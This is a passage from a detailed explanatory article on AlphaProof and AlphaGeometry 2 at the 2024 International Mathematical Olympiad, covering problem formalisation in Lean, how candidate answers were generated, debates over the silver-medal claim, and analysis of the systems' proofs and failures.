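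AlphaProof trains on single tactics, but Kimina-Prover reasons in ordinary language and then writes a whole proof, which makes its training examples much longer. Its network is also 24 times as large as AlphaProof's, and the compute needed to train on a given amount of text grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Each update therefore takes far more compute. But a model that can reason in words may need fewer examples, because it can infer through that reasoning that a trick from one variant applies to the original problem.

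## The 2024 contest and what "silver-medal level" means

The contestants sat the two papers in Bath, England, on 16 and 17 July 2024. Google DeepMind received the same six problems from the organizers, and people translated them by hand into formal languages. AlphaProof worked in Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2 used a special language for geometry. The company announced the results on 25 July. The last column of this table, taken from the British Mathematical Olympiad's results, gives a rough idea of how hard each problem was for strong students:

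| Problem | Subject | Task | Solved by | Points | Full solutions among the six British contestants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | Find all real numbers with a certain property | AlphaProof | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | Number theory | Find all pairs of whole numbers with a certain property | AlphaProof | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | Combinatorics | Prove a given statement | Neither | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Geometry | Prove a given statement | AlphaGeometry 2 | 7 | 6 |
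| 5 | Combinatorics | Find the fewest attempts that guarantee success | Neither | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | Algebra | Find the smallest possible bound | AlphaProof | 7 | 0 |

The systems' total of 28 points was one short of gold, which 58 of the 609 contestants won. They solved Problem 6, the hardest on the paper, which only five contestants solved, but missed Problem 5, which most of the British team solved. One British student also scored 28, but solved Problem 5 instead of Problem 6.

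The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the solutions under the IMO's rules. Gowers has won an IMO gold medal and the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Myers, the chair of the problem selection committee, has won two IMO gold medals.

Google DeepMind says one solution took minutes and the others took up to three days. Scientific American's *AI Reaches Silver-Medal Level at This Year's Math Olympiad* (2024) reports that some problems took more than 60 hours. AlphaGeometry 2 solved Problem 4 within 19 seconds of receiving the translation. The company's announcement did not give separate times for Problems 1, 2 and 6, so the quick solution may be the geometry one.

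### Finding the answer before proving it

Four of the six problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. This is awkward in Lean, where a theorem has to state exactly what it claims. In the forum discussion that Wieser opened in 2024, Floris van Doorn asked whether AlphaProof had started from a statement with a blank in place of the answer. For Problem 1 it would look roughly like this:

```lean
theorem imo_2024_p1 :
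    {α : ℝ | ∀ n : ℕ, 0 < n →
      (n : ℤ) ∣ ∑ i ∈ Finset.Icc 1 n, ⌊i * α⌋}
    = _ := by
  sorry
```

The expression in braces is the set of real numbers α for which ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊*n*α⌋ is a multiple of *n* for every positive whole number *n*. The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean "round down", and the underscore marks the blank. Wieser, who worked on AlphaProof, confirmed that the input had this form. The team had also added a safeguard against answers that would change what kind of object the equation compares.

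If the theorem only has a blank for the answer, a prover could fill it with a copy of the expression in braces. The theorem would then be true and trivial to prove, because every set equals itself, but it would not answer the question. Lean doesn't require an answer to be simpler than the problem, so the system needs a source of explicit answers, and the markers have to check that the final one is acceptable.

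That source was Gemini 1.5 Pro, a publicly available language model. In Wieser's 2025 thread, a forum user quoted the passage from Hubert and colleagues' article that describes this step. The team gave Gemini some hand-written examples and let it run Python programs, and it generated hundreds of candidate answers, including the correct ones for Problems 1, 2, 5 and 6. AlphaProof therefore had the right answer to Problem 5 but could not prove it.

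Most candidates did not need a serious attempt at a proof. Gowers explained on Twitter that many were equivalent to each other and that simple counterexamples eliminated many more, leaving a short list to work on. In Problem 1, for example, the candidate "all integers" would fail because α = 1 and *n* = 2 give the sum 1 + 2 = 3, which is not a multiple of 2. The candidate "only zero" would fail because α = 2 gives the sum 2 + 4 + … + 2*n* = *n*(*n* + 1), which is always a multiple of *n*, so 2 also works. The correct answer, the even integers, is consistent with both results.

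AlphaProof was well suited to this filtering because half of its attempts in the main training had been to disprove statements. The filtering also saved a great deal of computation, since TTRL on 200 candidates, at 500 TPU-days each, would take 100,000 TPU-days, more than the whole main training.

Google DeepMind's announcement credits AlphaProof with "determining the answer and proving it was correct". Some early readers thought that people had supplied the answers, because the Lean theorem that Google DeepMind published for Problem 6 contains the answer, 2. The published theorem is the finished version, in which the blank left for the answer has been filled in. When Heather Macbeth asked on the forum whether this was the "easy mode", with answers provided, Kevin Buzzard replied that it was the hard mode. Buzzard, a number theorist who leads a project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in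 Lean, said he would otherwise have harshly criticized the claim.

However, the proposed answers came from Gemini, not from AlphaProof's prover network. People gave Gemini examples of how to make such guesses, but did not give it the answers to the contest problems.

### AlphaGeometry 2

AlphaGeometry 2 combines a language model with a *symbolic engine*, a program that applies a fixed set of geometric rules to a diagram until it can deduce nothing more. Many Olympiad problems can't be solved this way until the solver adds something to the diagram, such as a midpoint or an extra circle. The rules can't determine which addition will help, so the language model suggests one and the engine runs again on the larger diagram.

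*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes several improvements on the original AlphaGeometry. The new engine is more than 300 times faster, cutting a test on 25 Olympiad problems from about 20 minutes to 3.4 seconds. The system also runs several searches at once with different language models. When an attempt fails, the search records any new facts about the original diagram in a shared database for the other searches to use.

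The team trained the language models on about 300 million theorems produced by a program. The program drew random diagrams, used the engine to deduce facts about them, and worked backwards to find which parts of the diagram each fact depended on. It did not start from any human-written problems. Unlike AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry 2 does not use reinforcement learning.

Problem 4 concerns a triangle *ABC* and asks for a proof that two angles add up to 180°. One angle has its vertex at the centre of the triangle's inscribed circle, and its sides pass through the midpoints of two edges. According to Chervonyi and colleagues, contestants would typically use trigonometry or complex numbers to handle the midpoints and the circle's centre together. AlphaGeometry 2 instead added a single point *E*, placed so that angle *AEB* is a right angle. This point creates pairs of similar triangles that connect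 the two angles, which allowed the engine to complete the proof. Myers gave the proof seven points.

The original AlphaGeometry could not express this problem because its language had no notation for sums of angles. Chervonyi and colleagues extended the language to cover 88 per cent of the geometry problems from the 2000 to 2024 Olympiads, up from 66 per cent. They translated those problems into 50 formal ones, of which AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42. Its engine alone solved 16. They estimated that an average gold medallist would solve 40.9 of the 50.

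### Comparing the systems with a silver medallist

In 2024, contestants who scored 22 to 28 points won silver. Google DeepMind applied the same scale to its systems. This is reasonable if the systems had the same problems, marking, time and input as the students, and if they count together as one contestant.

AlphaProof was given the same problems as the human contestants, and the problems were new. Myers mentioned on the forum that his committee had dropped one problem late in the selection because it was too similar to something already known. Most of AlphaProof's training took place before the contest, so it could not have learned these problems or their solutions in advance. It later trained on variants, but it generated those from the problems themselves.

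The marking was nearly the same as for the students. Scientific American reports that Gowers and Myers used the same criteria. They had little room for generosity on AlphaProof's solutions, because the kernel had already checked every step and the main remaining question was whether the Lean statements matched the problems. Van Doorn thought a student would get full marks for a proof with so many strange, pointless steps, since IMO markers forgive a lot as long as the correct argument is there. Kevin Lacker agreed that the proofs deserved full marks, calling them valid but weird.

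The lack of partial credit hurt the systems, since one more point, on Problem 3 or Problem 5, would have been enough for gold. Google DeepMind also tried a system that reasoned in ordinary language and could in principle have earned partial credit. The company said the results showed "great promise" but published no score.

The system took much longer than the contestants were allowed. Within minutes of the announcement, Buzzard asked whether a system that had needed three days for a single problem could claim a silver medal. He had no doubt that the students would have solved far more problems with three days for each. Wieser jokingly replied that a real medal probably had other requirements, such as being human and under 20.

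Gowers also agreed that the students would have scored higher with that much time. But he considered the result well beyond what earlier automatic provers could do, and he expected the times to fall as the systems became more efficient.

Hours are also a poor measure of effort for a computer. Luigi Massacci, one of the Lean experts who advised the project, noted on the forum that Google can do far more computation in a given number of hours than a mathematician with a laptop. A company could meet a time limit by using more chips, without making its program any better at mathematics. In *Google DeepMind AI system reaches milestone in global math contest*, Quach (2024) treats efficiency as the important difference, since students rely on intuition and consider far fewer possibilities. Alex Davies of Google DeepMind told Quach that AlphaProof explores fewer moves per attempt at a problem than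 chess or Go programs do. It still took much longer than the students did.

Critics also objected to the translation. Students read the problems in ordinary language and have to work out the mathematical meaning themselves, whereas AlphaProof received statements in which people had already done this. Gowers acknowledged the difference but wrote that the program had done the essential mathematics.

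The results support his view, because people did the most work for AlphaProof on Problem 5, which it failed to solve. Problems 1, 2 and 6 are nearly formulas already, so a translator adds little to them. Problem 5, about a snail trying to cross a board with hidden monsters, takes far more interpretation, and Myers singled it out as one that people could easily mistranslate.

A translator could also give a hint by choosing convenient definitions. When Myers wrote his own Lean solutions, he found himself changing the statements to make useful lemmas easier to express. He described Google DeepMind's practice as putting everything into the hypotheses of a single theorem, without auxiliary definitions, which leaves less room for such hints.

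The last assumption, that the systems count as one contestant, is the weakest except for the one about time. AlphaProof alone scored 21 points, enough for bronze, and AlphaGeometry 2 alone scored seven, too few for a medal. Gemini provided the candidate answers. A student has to handle every subject, whereas Google DeepMind built a separate system for geometry and gave it the geometry problem.

One reply is that a combination of programs can itself be a single system. Deciding that Problem 4 is about geometry takes little skill, and people do not object when a chess program uses separate components for openings and endgames. But this reply only works if each problem clearly belongs to one subject. Myers named three past Olympiad problems, including Problem 6 from 2020, that mix geometry with combinatorics and that AlphaGeometry 2 did not attempt. He suggested letting AlphaProof use AlphaGeometry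 for the geometric parts of a problem. The 2024 systems worked separately, so they could not combine their skills on such problems.

Hubert and colleagues use more careful wording than "silver-medal level". Their abstract gives a score equivalent to that of a silver medallist and mentions the several days of computation. This is accurate because it compares the scores without implying that the systems worked under the same conditions as the human contestants.

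### A shorter time limit and a different paper

With a limit of 4.5 hours for each day's paper, the systems would have missed silver. At least one of AlphaProof's three solutions took about three days, so AlphaProof could have finished at most two in time on the same hardware. With Problem 4, the systems could have scored at most 21 points, enough for bronze but one point short of silver. If two of AlphaProof's solutions took more than 60 hours, as Scientific American's wording suggests, the maximum falls to 14, below the bronze threshold of 16. If none of the three finished in time, the score would be 7.

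More chips would make AlphaProof faster, but probably not proportionally. Three days is 16 times as long as 4.5 hours, so if the slowest problem used 500 TPU-days, doing the same work in 4.5 hours would take about 2,700 chips running continuously instead of 170. Although AlphaProof can run many searches at once, TTRL is partly sequential because each improved network depends on proofs found with earlier ones.

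The score also depended on the choice of problems. Chervonyi and colleagues counted 45 geometry problems in the Olympiads from 2000 to 2024, or nearly two per year, but the 2024 Olympiad had only one. If a second geometry problem had replaced Problem 3 or Problem 5 and AlphaGeometry 2 had solved it, the systems would have scored 35. That would have been enough for gold in 2024 and in 2025, when the threshold was six points higher. If it had replaced one of the problems that AlphaProof solved, the score would have stayed at 28 at best.

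A rough estimate can take into account the chance of failing on any problem. If the systems solve problem *i* with probability *pᵢ* and get either zero or seven points for it, their expected score is

7 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*₆)

The probabilities for algebra, number theory and combinatorics can come from the solve rates that Hubert and colleagues measured on past Olympiad problems at different computing budgets. For geometry, AlphaGeometry 2's record of 42 out of 50 gives 84 per cent. The expected scores are then:

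| Paper | 12 TPU-hours per AlphaProof problem | 50 TPU-days | 500 TPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2024 mix of subjects | 19.5 | 22.8 | 24.2 |
| A second geometry problem instead of one in algebra | 21.7 | 23.9 | 25.0 |
| A second geometry problem instead of one in combinatorics | 24.4 | 27.4 | 28.6 |

At the largest budget, the systems would average about 24 points on exams with the 2024 mix of topics, which is still silver by that year's thresholds. Their actual score of 28 was somewhat better than expected. Replacing one combinatorics problem with a geometry problem would add more than four points and bring the average close to the gold threshold.

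The table also gives a less severe estimate of the time limit's effect. Chips that can do 500 TPU-days of work in three days can do about 31 TPU-days in 4.5 hours, which is between the first two budgets. The expected score on the 2024 mix would be between 19.5 and 22.8, near the boundary between bronze and silver.

These averages combine easy and hard problems, so they cannot predict the result on a particular exam paper. The medal thresholds would also change with the problems. A second geometry problem that was easy for students as well as for AlphaGeometry 2 would probably have raised the score needed for gold. The tables in *IMO medal boundaries* show how different rules for setting the thresholds would have worked in past years.

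In 2025 Google DeepMind gave that year's problems in ordinary language to a version of Gemini, which wrote its solutions in prose within the 4.5-hour limit and reached the gold-medal standard. But Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* cautions that the 2025 results do not show that language models had caught up with AlphaProof, because the models failed on that year's hardest problem.

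## The proofs AlphaProof found

AlphaProof's three contest proofs all earned full marks, but they vary widely in quality. The proof of Problem 2 uses the idea a strong contestant would use, while the proof of Problem 6 takes a route that few people would choose or want to read. Google DeepMind published all three in Lean, with explanatory comments by the project's Lean experts. In a forum discussion opened by Wieser, the experts said the proofs are hard to understand without these comments.

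### Problem 1: sums of rounded-down multiples

Problem 1 was to find every real number α such that ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊*n*α⌋ is a multiple of *n* for every positive integer *n*. The answer is the even integers. This set appears in AlphaProof's theorem as `{α : ℝ | ∃ k : ℤ, Even k ∧ α = k}`. Rute and Wieser (2024) confirm that this was one of the AI's own candidate answers.

Even integers work because α = 2*m* gives a sum of 2*m*(1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *mn*(*n* + 1). Showing that no other number works is harder. The first solution in the IMO's *Problems with Solutions* (2024) splits α into an integer *k* and a remainder ε, with 0 ≤ ε < 1. If *k* is even, its contribution to the sum is always a multiple of *n*, so ⌊ε⌋ + ⌊2ε⌋ + … + ⌊*n*ε⌋ must also be a multiple of *n*.

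The main step is to apply this condition to *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on in turn. The first term, ⌊ε⌋, is 0. Whenever all the terms before the *n*th are 0, the whole sum equals ⌊*n*ε⌋. That number is a multiple of *n* but smaller than *n*, so it is also 0. So *n*ε is less than 1 for every *n*, which is possible only if ε = 0. For example, α = 0.3 fails at *n* = 4, where the terms are 0, 0, 0 and 1. If *k* is odd, the same method gives ⌊*n*ε⌋ = *n* − 1 for every *n*. Then ε is at least 1 − 1/*n* for every *n*, which contradicts ε < 1.

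Chen (2024), in *IMO 2024 Solution Notes*, shortens the work by noting that adding 2 to α changes the sum by *n*(*n* + 1), so it is enough to check values between −1 and 1. The version dated 26 July 2024 contains a mistake. For negative α, it takes the smallest *m* with *m*α ≤ −1 and gives the sum of the first *m* terms as −(*m* − 1), which is not a multiple of *m*. But if α = −1/2, then *m* = 2 and the terms are −1 and −1. Their sum is a multiple of 2, so the argument fails to rule out this α. Taking the smallest *m* with *m*α < −1 fixes the argument, because the last term is then −2 and the sum is −(*m* + 1). Lean would have rejected the original step, which experienced readers can easily miss.

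### Problem 2: the number *ab* + 1

Problem 2 asks for which positive integers *a* and *b* the greatest common divisor of *a*ⁿ + *b* and *b*ⁿ + *a* eventually stops changing as *n* grows. The pair (1, 1) works, since both numbers are always 2. The task is to prove that no other pair works.

The pair (2, 3), for example, fails because the greatest common divisor never settles on one value. At *n* = 5 the two numbers are 35 and 245, and their greatest common divisor is 35. At *n* = 6 they are 67 and 731, and it is 1. The number 7, which is 2 × 3 + 1, divides both numbers at *n* = 5, 11, 17 and so on, but not at *n* = 6, 12 or 18.

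The general proof does the same with *K* = *ab* + 1. This number has no factor in common with *a* or *b*, so Euler's theorem applies. It provides an exponent φ(*K*) such that *a* and *b*, raised to any multiple of φ(*K*), leave remainder 1 when divided by *K*. Now consider

*a*(*a*ⁿ + *b*) = *a*ⁿ⁺¹ + *ab*

If *n* + 1 is a multiple of φ(*K*), the right side leaves the same remainder when divided by *K* as 1 + *ab*, which equals *K*, so *K* divides the right side. Since *a* and *K* have no common factor, *K* also divides *a*ⁿ + *b*. By the same reasoning, *K* divides *b*ⁿ + *a*. This happens for infinitely many *n*, so if the greatest common divisor eventually equals a constant *g*, then *K* divides *g*.

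Next let *n* be a large multiple of φ(*K*). Then *a*ⁿ + *b* leaves the same remainder as 1 + *b* when divided by *K*. Since *K* divides *g* and *g* divides *a*ⁿ + *b*, *K* = *ab* + 1 must divide *b* + 1. This is possible only if *a* = 1, and swapping *a* and *b* in the argument gives *b* = 1.

The hard part is thinking of *ab* + 1. Chen motivates it by imagining *n* = −1, which would turn the two numbers into 1/*a* + *b* = (*ab* + 1)/*a* and 1/*b* + *a* = (*ab* + 1)/*b*. The problem doesn't allow a negative exponent, but Euler's theorem gives positive exponents that behave the same way modulo *K*, where only remainders on division by *K* matter. When Chen wrote the notes, nobody seemed to know a solution that avoided *ab* + 1 or its prime factors. Small cases can also mislead. For the pair (18, 9), which Chen recommends for testing ideas, the greatest common divisor is 9 at *n* = 2, 3, 4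 and 5, but at *n* = 161 it is a multiple of 163.

AlphaProof found this idea, and its proof takes the steps in an unusual order. The official proof shows that *ab* + 1 divides *g* and then deduces that *a* = *b* = 1. AlphaProof first proved that *a* = *b* = 1 would follow if *ab* + 1 divided *g*, and then proved that *ab* + 1 does divide *g*. The logic is the same, but a person would probably hesitate to work out a claim's consequences before having some reason to believe it.

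Lean's `suffices` tactic makes this order natural. It introduces an intermediate claim and leaves two goals, one to finish the proof using the claim and one to prove the claim. Jireh Loreaux noticed in the forum discussion that AlphaProof used it repeatedly. Kevin Lacker guessed that the search leaves tactics in the order it found them, whereas a person would rearrange them to read forwards.

AlphaProof's argument closely matches Solution 3 in the IMO booklet, the shortest of the three. The other two solutions first prove a lemma about the possible values of *g*, which Solution 3 doesn't need. Joseph Myers explained on the forum that Solution 3 came from Ben Green's mark scheme and was simpler than the solutions on the shortlist. The first published version of the booklet only described it in a comment.

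### Problem 6: a functional equation with an "or"

Problem 6 concerns functions *f* that turn each rational number into a rational number. For every *x* and *y*, at least one of these equations must hold:

*f*(*x* + *f*(*y*)) = *f*(*x*) + *y*  or  *f*(*f*(*x*) + *y*) = *x* + *f*(*y*)

Such functions are called *aquaesulian*. The problem is to find the smallest *c* such that, for every such function, *f*(*r*) + *f*(−*r*) takes at most *c* different values as *r* varies. The answer is 2. A proof has to give an aquaesulian function for which the sum takes two values, and show that no such function gives more than two.

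Chen gives the example *f*(*x*) = ⌊2*x*⌋ − *x*, which shows why the "or" is there. The first equation holds when the fractional part of 2*x* is at least that of 2*y*, and the second holds when it is at most that of 2*y*. At least one equation always holds, but neither holds for every pair. For this function, *f*(*r*) + *f*(−*r*) is 0 if 2*r* is a whole number and −1 otherwise.

To show that there can't be a third value, people usually start by proving general properties of *f*. Setting *y* = *x* makes the two equations identical and gives *f*(*x* + *f*(*x*)) = *x* + *f*(*x*). Now suppose that *f*(*a*) = *f*(*b*). We can assume, swapping *a* and *b* if necessary, that the first equation holds for *x* = *a* and *y* = *b*, so *f*(*a* + *f*(*b*)) = *f*(*a*) + *b*. Since *f*(*b*) = *f*(*a*), the left side also equals *a* + *f*(*a*), and therefore *a* = *b*. This means that *f* is *injective*: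 it never takes the same value twice. Setting *x* = 0 in the earlier identity gives *f*(*f*(0)) = *f*(0), so *f*(0) = 0 by injectivity.

Setting *y* = −*f*(*x*) then gives *f*(−*f*(*x*)) = −*x*, whichever equation holds. Every rational number is therefore a value of *f*, so *f* is also *surjective* and has an inverse, *f*⁻¹. The same identity gives *f*(−*r*) = −*f*⁻¹(*r*), so the sum in the problem equals *f*(*r*) − *f*⁻¹(*r*). The first solution in the IMO booklet finishes by assuming that this difference takes two different nonzero values and deriving a contradiction.

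Chen's notes contain a quicker finish, from Abel George Mathew, that needs only injectivity. Write *S*(*r*) for *f*(*r*) + *f*(−*r*), and suppose that *f*(*s* + *f*(*r*)) = *f*(*s*) + *r*. Applying the original condition to the numbers *s* + *f*(*r*) and −*r* leaves two possibilities. One is *f*(*s* + *S*(*r*)) = *f*(*s*), which makes *S*(*r*) zero because *f* is injective. The other is

*f*(*f*(*s*)) = *s* + *S*(*r*)

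Let *a* and *b* be two numbers for which *S* is not zero. Swapping them if necessary, we can assume that the supposition holds for *s* = *a* and *r* = *b*. It also holds for *s* = *r* = *a*, as the first step showed. So *f*(*f*(*a*)) equals both *a* + *S*(*b*) and *a* + *S*(*a*), and therefore *S*(*a*) = *S*(*b*). This means *S* takes at most one nonzero value, and since *S*(0) = 0, it takes at most two values in total.

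AlphaProof repeatedly substituted particular expressions into the condition and worked through the resulting cases until each ended in a contradiction or the desired conclusion. A 2025 blog review of the contest proofs found no general fact about *f* in its argument. Because of the "or" in the condition, each substitution can split a case in two, so ten in a row could produce as many as 1,024 cases, though many would end early.

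AlphaProof scores a proof by its longest branch, so splitting a proof into a hundred short cases scores no worse than having just one. Lean also keeps track of every open case, a task where a person working by hand would be likely to make a mistake. A contestant with four and a half hours for three problems could hardly attempt the same proof.

The human approach also proves more than the problem requires. The Lean community's *IMO 2024 Q6*, a formal proof written by a person, follows the official solution, and its key observation is the identity *f*(−*f*(−*x*)) = *x*. Its proof of the upper bound works in any commutative group, meaning any system where addition and subtraction obey the usual rules. Only the example that reaches two values needs the rational numbers.

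### How much one tactic can do

One of the benchmark proofs that Hubert and colleagues printed is short for a different reason. Problem 2 of the 2020 Olympiad takes real numbers *a* ≥ *b* ≥ *c* ≥ *d* > 0 that add up to 1, and asks for a proof that

(*a* + 2*b* + 3*c* + 4*d*) · *a*ᵃ · *b*ᵇ · *c*ᶜ · *d*ᵈ < 1

The variable exponents are the obstacle. AlphaProof's first tactic removes them with the weighted inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, which Mathlib already contains. Using the four numbers as their own weights, it gives

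*a*ᵃ · *b*ᵇ · *c*ᶜ · *d*ᵈ ≤ *a*² + *b*² + *c*² + *d*²

It is now enough to prove that (*a* + 2*b* + 3*c* + 4*d*)(*a*² + *b*² + *c*² + *d*²) is less than 1, which equals (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*)³. A person could do this by expanding the product over the four squares and bounding each term. For example, *a*²(*a* + 2*b* + 3*c* + 4*d*) is at most *a*²(*a* + 3*b* + 3*c* + 3*d*), because *d* ≤ *b*. The terms with *b*², *c*² and *d*² have similar upper bounds, and the four bounds add up to less than (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*)³.

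AlphaProof handled all of this with a single use of `nlinarith`, a tactic that multiplies known facts together and looks for a combination of the products that proves the goal. AlphaProof gave it the inequality just proved and four hints: `pow_three (a-b)` and the same fact applied to *b* − *c*, *c* − *d* and 1 − *a*. `pow_three` only states that *x*³ = *x* · (*x* · *x*), which is true of any number. The hints probably help because `nlinarith` looks for squares in its input and adds the fact that each is at least zero. The hint about *a* − *b* would thus supply (*a* − *b*)² ≥ 0, which a person would normally state directly. AlphaProof chose the right theorem and hints, and an ordinary algorithm completed the proof.

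### Idle steps and strange notation

One of the contest proofs contains `(u<|@@↑(( (-a ))))` where `u (-a)` would do. Floris van Doorn pointed out that the extra symbols have no effect, because *a* is already a rational number and needs no conversion. Loreaux had not known that Lean would accept some of the notation. Similarly, several of the benchmark proofs use `and` as a variable name, and the proof of a 2016 Putnam problem about an integral separately considers the case in which there are no real numbers.

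The proof of Problem 2 opens with the oddest step, an induction on the number 12, written as `(10)+2`. Induction normally proves a statement for every whole number by proving it for the first and then showing that each case implies the next. Nothing in Problem 2 depends on 12, so the "first case" is the entire problem and the "next case" is to derive the statement from itself. AlphaProof solved the problem in the first case, then proved the next case with `congr 26`, though Lean has a simple tactic, `assumption`, for a goal that is already among the hypotheses.

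One explanation is that AlphaProof is not rewarded for elegance. This explains the redundant symbols well, since they carry no penalty, but it explains the induction less well, since that adds a step and so carries a small penalty. A forum participant mentioned that Leela, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero, once had a similar problem with aimless moves. Its developers largely fixed it, in part by having the network predict how many moves were left. AlphaProof's network already predicts the remaining steps, so this alone was evidently not enough to prevent the problem.

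Kim Morrison saw the syntax as a sign that AlphaProof had learned mainly by practising against Lean rather than by reading human proofs. This is plausible because training reinforces whatever a successful proof contains, including odd but harmless expressions, and no human reader objects to them. The search may add to the effect, since it follows unusual tactics almost as readily as conventional ones.

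Another possibility, Myers suggested, is that AlphaProof learned to insert harmless steps where it needed more time to "think". Language models sometimes give better answers if they first produce extra text, even meaningless text, because each additional word allows more computation. If Myers is right, the nonsense shows which steps were hard. This idea explains filler inside a tactic better than it explains a whole tactic that does nothing. The network writes each word of a tactic based on the words before it, but it reads the proof state afresh for the next tactic, so it can't carry unfinished work over.

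An idle tactic could still help if it changes the proof state even slightly, because the network then generates a new batch of tactics. It would generate another batch for the old state only after a very long search. The induction on 12 may have been an easy way to get more suggestions. One could test this by removing idle steps from the training data and seeing whether the prover solves fewer problems. If it solved just as many, the idle steps would be a learned pattern that doesn't help.

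Some of the mess is easy to remove. David Renshaw published an animated walk-through of a heavily cleaned-up version of the Problem 2 proof. The Problem 6 proof is harder to clean up, because tidying the notation would leave the long list of cases. Jason Gross gave an extreme example on the forum, where he wrote that someone could in principle prove Fermat's Last Theorem for all numbers up to 10¹⁰⁰ by checking every case, but turning that into the short general proof would be about as hard as finding it from scratch.

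Proofs that AI systems write in ordinary language have been easier to read. After the 2025 Olympiad, Google DeepMind (2025) quoted the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, as saying that graders found Gemini's solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow.

### Were the proofs creative?

Readers disagreed about this partly because "creative" can describe several qualities. A proof might introduce an unusual construction, an object that the problem doesn't mention and standard methods don't suggest. It might contain a new lemma, a general fact that explains the result and is useful elsewhere. Or it might be much shorter than the proof most people would find.

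The whole proof of Problem 2 depends on the number *ab* + 1, which the problem doesn't mention. This construction is arguably unusual, but it was not new to mathematics. Chen traces the trick of imagining *n* = −1 to Problem 4 of the 2005 Olympiad, which may well have been among AlphaProof's million training problems. AlphaProof's achievement on Problem 2 was to find this one decisive idea. When the 2025 blog review tested o4-mini-high, an OpenAI language model of the time, the model failed in about a dozen attempts, but it wrote a valid informal proof once it had the hint to work modulo *ab* + 1 and apply Euler's theorem.

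The example function in Problem 6 is a better candidate. Without it, a proof could show only that two values are enough, not that two are sometimes necessary. Chen found ⌊2*x*⌋ − *x* by studying the sum *x* + *f*(*x*). Its values form a set closed under addition, and the two obvious solutions make that set either zero alone or all the rational numbers. Chen guessed that a less obvious solution might produce the whole numbers. Many people found a different function, 2⌊*x*⌋ − *x*. So the construction is not obvious, but there is a systematic way to find it.

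One of AlphaProof's benchmark proofs uses the usual construction in unfamiliar notation. The problem, from the 2002 Putnam, is to prove that among any five points on a sphere, some four lie in one closed hemisphere. The usual solution is to draw a great circle through two of the points. At least two of the other three must then lie on the same side or on the circle. In the proof that Hubert and colleagues printed, AlphaProof put one point and the negative of another into the first two rows of a matrix and filled the third row with zeros. The matrix has determinant zero, so some nonzero vector is perpendicular to both rows. Reversing the sign of a point makes no difference to this, so the vector is also perpendicular to both original points and defines the same great circle.

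New lemmas are harder to find in the contest proofs. The claim that *ab* + 1 divides *g* is a real intermediate result, but people use the same one. Problem 6 offered the best opportunity, because injectivity and the identity *f*(−*f*(−*x*)) = *x* turn a confusing condition into a question about a function and its inverse. AlphaProof's case analysis appears to contain no comparable insight.

AlphaProof's proof of Problem 2 was short and used the simplest official argument, while its proof of Problem 6 was very long. The written proof of the 2020 inequality is short, but the `nlinarith` tactic did most of the algebra.

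In Google DeepMind's announcement, Gowers called it "very impressive" that the program could come up with a non-obvious construction. The 2025 blog review called the solution to Problem 6 a complete grind and doubted that it showed any interesting mathematics. The announcement does not identify the construction, and Gowers may have meant either the function in Problem 6 or the extra point that AlphaGeometry 2 added in Problem 4. If he meant the function, both verdicts can be right, because he was praising the example that reaches two values and the review was criticizing the proof that there cannot be a third.

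A proof that is a grind can still be useful to a mathematician. Morrison described how researchers often need to know that a smaller statement is true before spending weeks on a larger argument. Reliable confirmation from a prover would help even if nobody could understand its proof. It would not explain why the statement is true, and for Problem 6 the human solutions explain that better.

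## Why the combinatorics problems failed

AlphaProof missed both combinatorics problems in the 2024 contest, Problems 3 and 5. This was the most likely outcome, since with its largest computing budget it solves about 20 per cent of past Olympiad combinatorics problems and so would miss two typical ones 64 per cent of the time. It is harder to explain why it solves so few, when it solves more than 70 per cent in algebra and number theory.

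The problems' difficulty for people explains AlphaProof's failure on Problem 3 but not on Problem 5. Eight of the 609 contestants solved Problem 3 in full, 501 scored nothing on it, and the average was 0.44 points out of 7. Problem 5 was much easier. *Diverse Inference and Verification for Advanced Reasoning* (Drori, Longhitano and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 2.25 for it. AlphaProof failed on Problem 5 but solved the far harder Problem 6.

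### Problem 5: a snail and hidden monsters

Turbo the snail has to get from the top row to the bottom row of a board with 2024 rows and 2023 columns. Every row except the top and bottom hides one monster, and no column contains more than one. Turbo can start anywhere in the top row and moves one cell at a time, up, down or sideways. If he meets a monster, the attempt ends and he goes back to the top. The monsters never move, and he remembers which cells were safe. The task is to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees he reaches the bottom.

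There are 2022 monsters and 2023 columns, so one column must be free of monsters. Turbo could try one column per attempt and be sure of success within 2023 attempts, but the minimum number of attempts that guarantees success is only 3.

Two attempts are not enough. The first cell Turbo enters in the second row may contain a monster. That monster blocks the way down its column, so on his second attempt he has to enter the third row in a different column. The first cell he enters there may also contain a monster.

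Turbo can use the first of his three attempts to walk along the second row until he finds its monster. Suppose the monster is not at either end of the row. Its column contains no other monster, so every cell below it is safe, and he only has to get round it. He can pass it on the left, step down to the third row and move across to the cell under the monster, or do the same on the right. The third row's single monster can't block both routes, so one of the next two attempts succeeds.

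If the monster is at the left end, Turbo can't pass it on that side. On the second attempt he follows a staircase towards the lower right, alternating steps down and right. He reaches the bottom unless he meets another monster. If he does, on the third attempt he follows the same staircase to the row above the new monster, steps down one column sooner, and walks left along the new monster's row, which has no other monster, to the edge of the board. He then goes straight down the left column, whose only monster is already above him.

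Chen calls the answer surprising and proves it for every board with at least four rows and one more row than columns. In any strategy that works, Turbo must be prepared to follow a staircase like this one. On a large board, he must also use the cells he has already crossed safely, because no strategy can guarantee that two attempts will reveal monsters whose positions alone are enough to identify a safe path.

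### Stating Problem 5 in Lean

Translating Problem 5 for AlphaProof reportedly took people more than a day. The board is simple, but the word "guarantees" is hard to translate because it refers to a strategy, which is a function that takes what Turbo has learned so far and returns his next path. A strategy guarantees success only if it works for every placement of the monsters. Gowers remarked that people find strategies natural to think about, even though they are awkward to define formally.

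With the right definitions in place, the theorem takes only a few lines. This is a simplified form of the statement that Myers wrote, which appears in Compfiles, a catalogue of competition problems in Lean:

```lean
theorem turbo :
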